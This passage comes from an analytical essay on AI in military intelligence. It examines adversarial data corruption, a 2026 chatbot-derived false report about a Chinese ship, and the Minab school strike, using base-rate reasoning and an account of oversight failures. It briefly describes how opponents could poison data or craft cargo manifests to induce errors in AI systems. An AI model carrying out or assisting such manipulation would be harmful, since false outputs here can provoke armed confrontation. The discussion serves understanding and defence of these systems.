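The wooden launchers, tyres and false positions fit this argument well, as do the cost-conscious spammers in Dalvi's game. No public case shows an opponent using a mathematically designed attack to defeat an intelligence algorithm in operational use. This agrees with what DARPA and TrojAI's evaluators have reported.

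That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dummy launcher is easier to discover than an altered pixel. If investigators eventually notice 80 per cent of crude deceptions but only 5 per cent of computed ones, they will find 16 crude cases for every computed one even when the two are equally common. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied criminals, who need a quick return. A state preparing for one decisive day can spend years on a single attack and has more reason to keep it hidden. Apruzzese and colleagues argue persuasively about where a defender should start, but their argument can't rule out computed attacks.

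Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as militaries adopt AI that analyzes large amounts of data, their opponents will have a reason and an opportunity to corrupt that data as a military strategy. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting decision support systems, and Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find American bases. Bresnick and Probasco also expect serious consequences for civilians who use data.

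In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an actor linked to Iran had used its Claude models to help build software for tracking the US Navy from public information. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) lists ship and aircraft transponder identifiers and searches for commercial satellite images among the resulting material. The United States could mislead such software by falsifying the transponder data, but merchant crews use the same data to avoid collisions.

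The main evidence for the prediction is that data corruption is already cheap and common at sea and online. Corrupting data to fool an AI system is a smaller step from there than inventing a new kind of weapon. The prediction is less certain for data that an agency collects and keeps itself. An opponent may also hesitate to corrupt public data that its own forces use. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a warning about a related danger from a leader in special operations, the branch of the US military where the false report about the Chinese ship began.

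### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN in September that the report was false. Their sources gave this sequence of events, which Schuler summarises:

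1. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then went round the military.
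4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation.

The account comes from four anonymous people familiar with the episode, only two of whom described the preparations for boarding. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. No official has publicly confirmed the story, and none appears to have denied it.

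Accounts also differ over who made the mistake. The Straits Times wrote in its web page summary that the analyst had misidentified the material, but in the article itself it attributed the error to a chatbot the analyst had used. Both versions come from CNN's reporting, so the difference is probably due to loose editing rather than conflicting witnesses. Both could also be true, since the analyst may have accepted the chatbot's mistake without checking it.

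The public accounts do not identify the chatbot, include the question it was asked or establish whether the analyst checked its answer against the manifest. The chatbot may have hallucinated the nuclear link, or it may have failed to convey uncertainty by presenting an ordinary industrial part's possible nuclear use as certain. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the claim about war is a judgement about what China would have done.

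An alarm about nuclear cargo is especially prone to the base-rate problem. Suppose one ship in 100,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot never misses them but wrongly reports them for one harmless ship in 1,000. It would classify 99.9 per cent of ships correctly, yet only 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. If the analyst already had good reason to suspect this ship, and put the prior chance at 1 in 100, about 91 per cent of such alarms would be real. A commander therefore needed to know what evidence had pointed to the ship before anyone consulted the chatbot.

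The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A reader can't give such a report the extra scrutiny that the British officials gave findings they knew came from AI. No public account reveals whether the analyst disclosed the chatbot's role, as Directive 203 would require.

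People stopped the operation by manually checking the underlying intelligence, but aircraft were already in the air. Checking it before the report circulated would have taken some of an analyst's time. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the central office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. It is unclear whether a full staff would have prevented the episode.

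### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the most careful count of the dead, from the monitoring group Airwars, which identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and put the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media have given higher figures.

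The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. The building had once belonged to the base, but Iran had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade before the attack. Iran restricted access for foreign journalists and shut down the internet, so outside researchers worked from satellite images, videos and interviews.

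The Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System during the campaign, which has led to claims that AI caused the strike. The evidence for those claims is much weaker than the evidence on other points.

| Claim | Public evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Verified video, satellite images and early US assessments described by officials | The administration has not formally accepted responsibility |
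| Planners relied on outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials speaking to several news organisations | President Trump has called it possible |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Unnamed sources speaking to CNN | The Defense Department cites a continuing investigation |
| Reliance on AI caused the error | Maven's general role in the campaign | Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault |

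The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and its analysis of images indicated that a precision strike had damaged the school at about the same time. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. President Trump, who had not read the Pentagon's report, told reporters in June, "I don't think it was us". The physical evidence and US officials' accounts agree, so American responsibility is about as well established as it can be without an official admission. The number of munitions that hit the school is still unknown.

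Two sources told Reuters (2026) in March that the people who prepared the targets appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a later investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry.

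A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people developing targets did not know. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may be talking to the same reporters, but they agree on specific details, and nobody has offered another explanation for how the school became a target.

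Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN's earlier finding that senior commanders bypassed critical databases' warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development software and prompted users to re-verify old intelligence.

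This claim and the story of the lost note can both be true, because a general alert that a record is old can reach a commander even if a specific note that the building is a school does not. The two failures need different remedies. Linking the databases would have delivered the note, while acting on the alert required someone with the authority to stop a strike until an analyst had looked at a new picture.

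Nobody has published how many targets carried the alert. If nine in ten did, commanders could have learned very little from it about which ones were dangerous, and people who see the same warning all day tend to stop reading it. That would help explain the decision but hardly excuse it, given the legal duty to verify targets. The school also had an official website, which Reuters found in archived copies. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command did *target vetting*, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify it.

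### How much did AI contribute in Minab?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *How AI is shaping the war in Iran* (Howard, 2026) attributes the school strike to AI-driven data. None of these reports shows that Maven or Claude suggested the school as a target, or that a person would have rejected it without the software.

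Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, and a lack of public evidence is a weak defence while the investigation remains secret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Officials told The New York Times in March that the strike probably resulted from a kind of human error common in wartime.

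Human error fits the timeline better. The database entry for the building was wrong before Claude existed, and no one has reported that AI was involved in the failure to pass on the 2019 note. If Maven took its description of the building from that database, it could have processed the entry correctly and still presented a school as a naval facility. Even a good test of how well Maven recognises tanks or buildings in imagery would not have revealed the problem.

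Software can still make such an error deadlier by producing more targets. Suppose one database entry in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. A list of 1,000 targets from that database would be 99.9 per cent accurate on average, but would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such building. If planners could prepare only 50 targets a day, the chance would be about 5 per cent on the first day, and they would have time to examine the rest before striking them. Investigators could test this explanation by checking how long anyone spent on the Minab entry and whether the software had shortened that time.

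Some targeting experts interviewed by the Los Angeles Times see more automation as part of the solution. A program could compare every proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. This would probably have caught a school with its own website. But if the program automatically removed any target marked as a school on a public map, an opponent would have a strong reason to add fake schools to maps. The reviewer should therefore check a mismatch against a recent image, which in this case might have shown the murals around the schoolyard.

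### The missing official findings

The Defense Department announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a higher-level investigation. Reuters (2026) explained that the US military typically does this to give investigators more independence. Lawmakers have said that the general submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April.

The military normally assesses the effects of a notable strike in three stages. CNN's sources said that analysts finished the first two within a week and found indications of US responsibility. The third stage, usually carried out by the Defense Intelligence Agency, would have reviewed all the relevant images and other intelligence. The Pentagon had still not ordered this stage in early July. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time,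 but another source said they could have.

In July, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported on pressure from Congress to publish the findings. In October, Bloomberg found that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, and none appear to have been officially released in the days since. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the August 2021 Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month.

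Publication might not settle everything. Two researchers writing for the legal site Just Security draw on a study of more than 200 US military investigations into civilian harm, which found numerous shortcomings. The legal question also depends on details that only the military has. According to Just Security, the naval buildings on the same block were lawful targets, and the main factual dispute concerns the school building. The legal answer will depend more on what the commanders knew and could feasibly have checked than on whether their software counted as AI.

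### Mistakes that needed no opponent

Nobody has produced evidence that an adversary caused either the ship report or the Minab strike. China is not known to have planted a false manifest, and Iran did not hide the school, which had a website. If the public accounts are right, neither robust accuracy nor a perfect defence against prompt injection would have helped. The Pentagon needed a current record of the building, and the analyst needed to check a chatbot's answer against its sources.

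An opponent could also exploit these weaknesses. If an analyst's chatbot can accidentally misreport a harmless manifest as a nuclear shipment, someone could write a manifest that makes this error more likely and provoke a confrontation between two rivals. A military that doesn't update its target list will also keep bombing buildings the enemy has left. In both examples, the opponent only needs to know about the weakness, which a news story can reveal.

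The two worst cases here were accidents, but that doesn't show that accidents are more dangerous than deception. Victims of a successful deception often don't know they were deceived, and those who do have good reason to keep quiet so that the opponent doesn't learn what worked. The ship story became public only because four people talked to reporters. Journalists are also far more likely to hear about an operation that nearly started a war than about a bad summary that wasted an afternoon.

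Case reports also lack a denominator. One false report by the time of the ship incident would be an error rate of 1 per cent if analysts had sent out 100 reports written with AI, but 0.001 per cent if they had sent out 100,000. Nobody outside the government knows how many they sent out, or how many other reports were wrong without anyone noticing. There is no public count of how often AI found a real shipment, or stopped a strike by spotting a school that a tired analyst had missed.

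Counting the errors in even a single campaign can require people on the ground. During the 1999 war in Kosovo, Serbian forces built a fake bridge from plastic sheeting and fake artillery from logs and old truck wheels, and NATO aircraft bombed them. NATO first claimed to have destroyed about 120 tanks, but Newsweek reported a year later that US Air Force investigators who searched the battlefield had found 14. NATO disputed that figure and stood by its revised count of 93.
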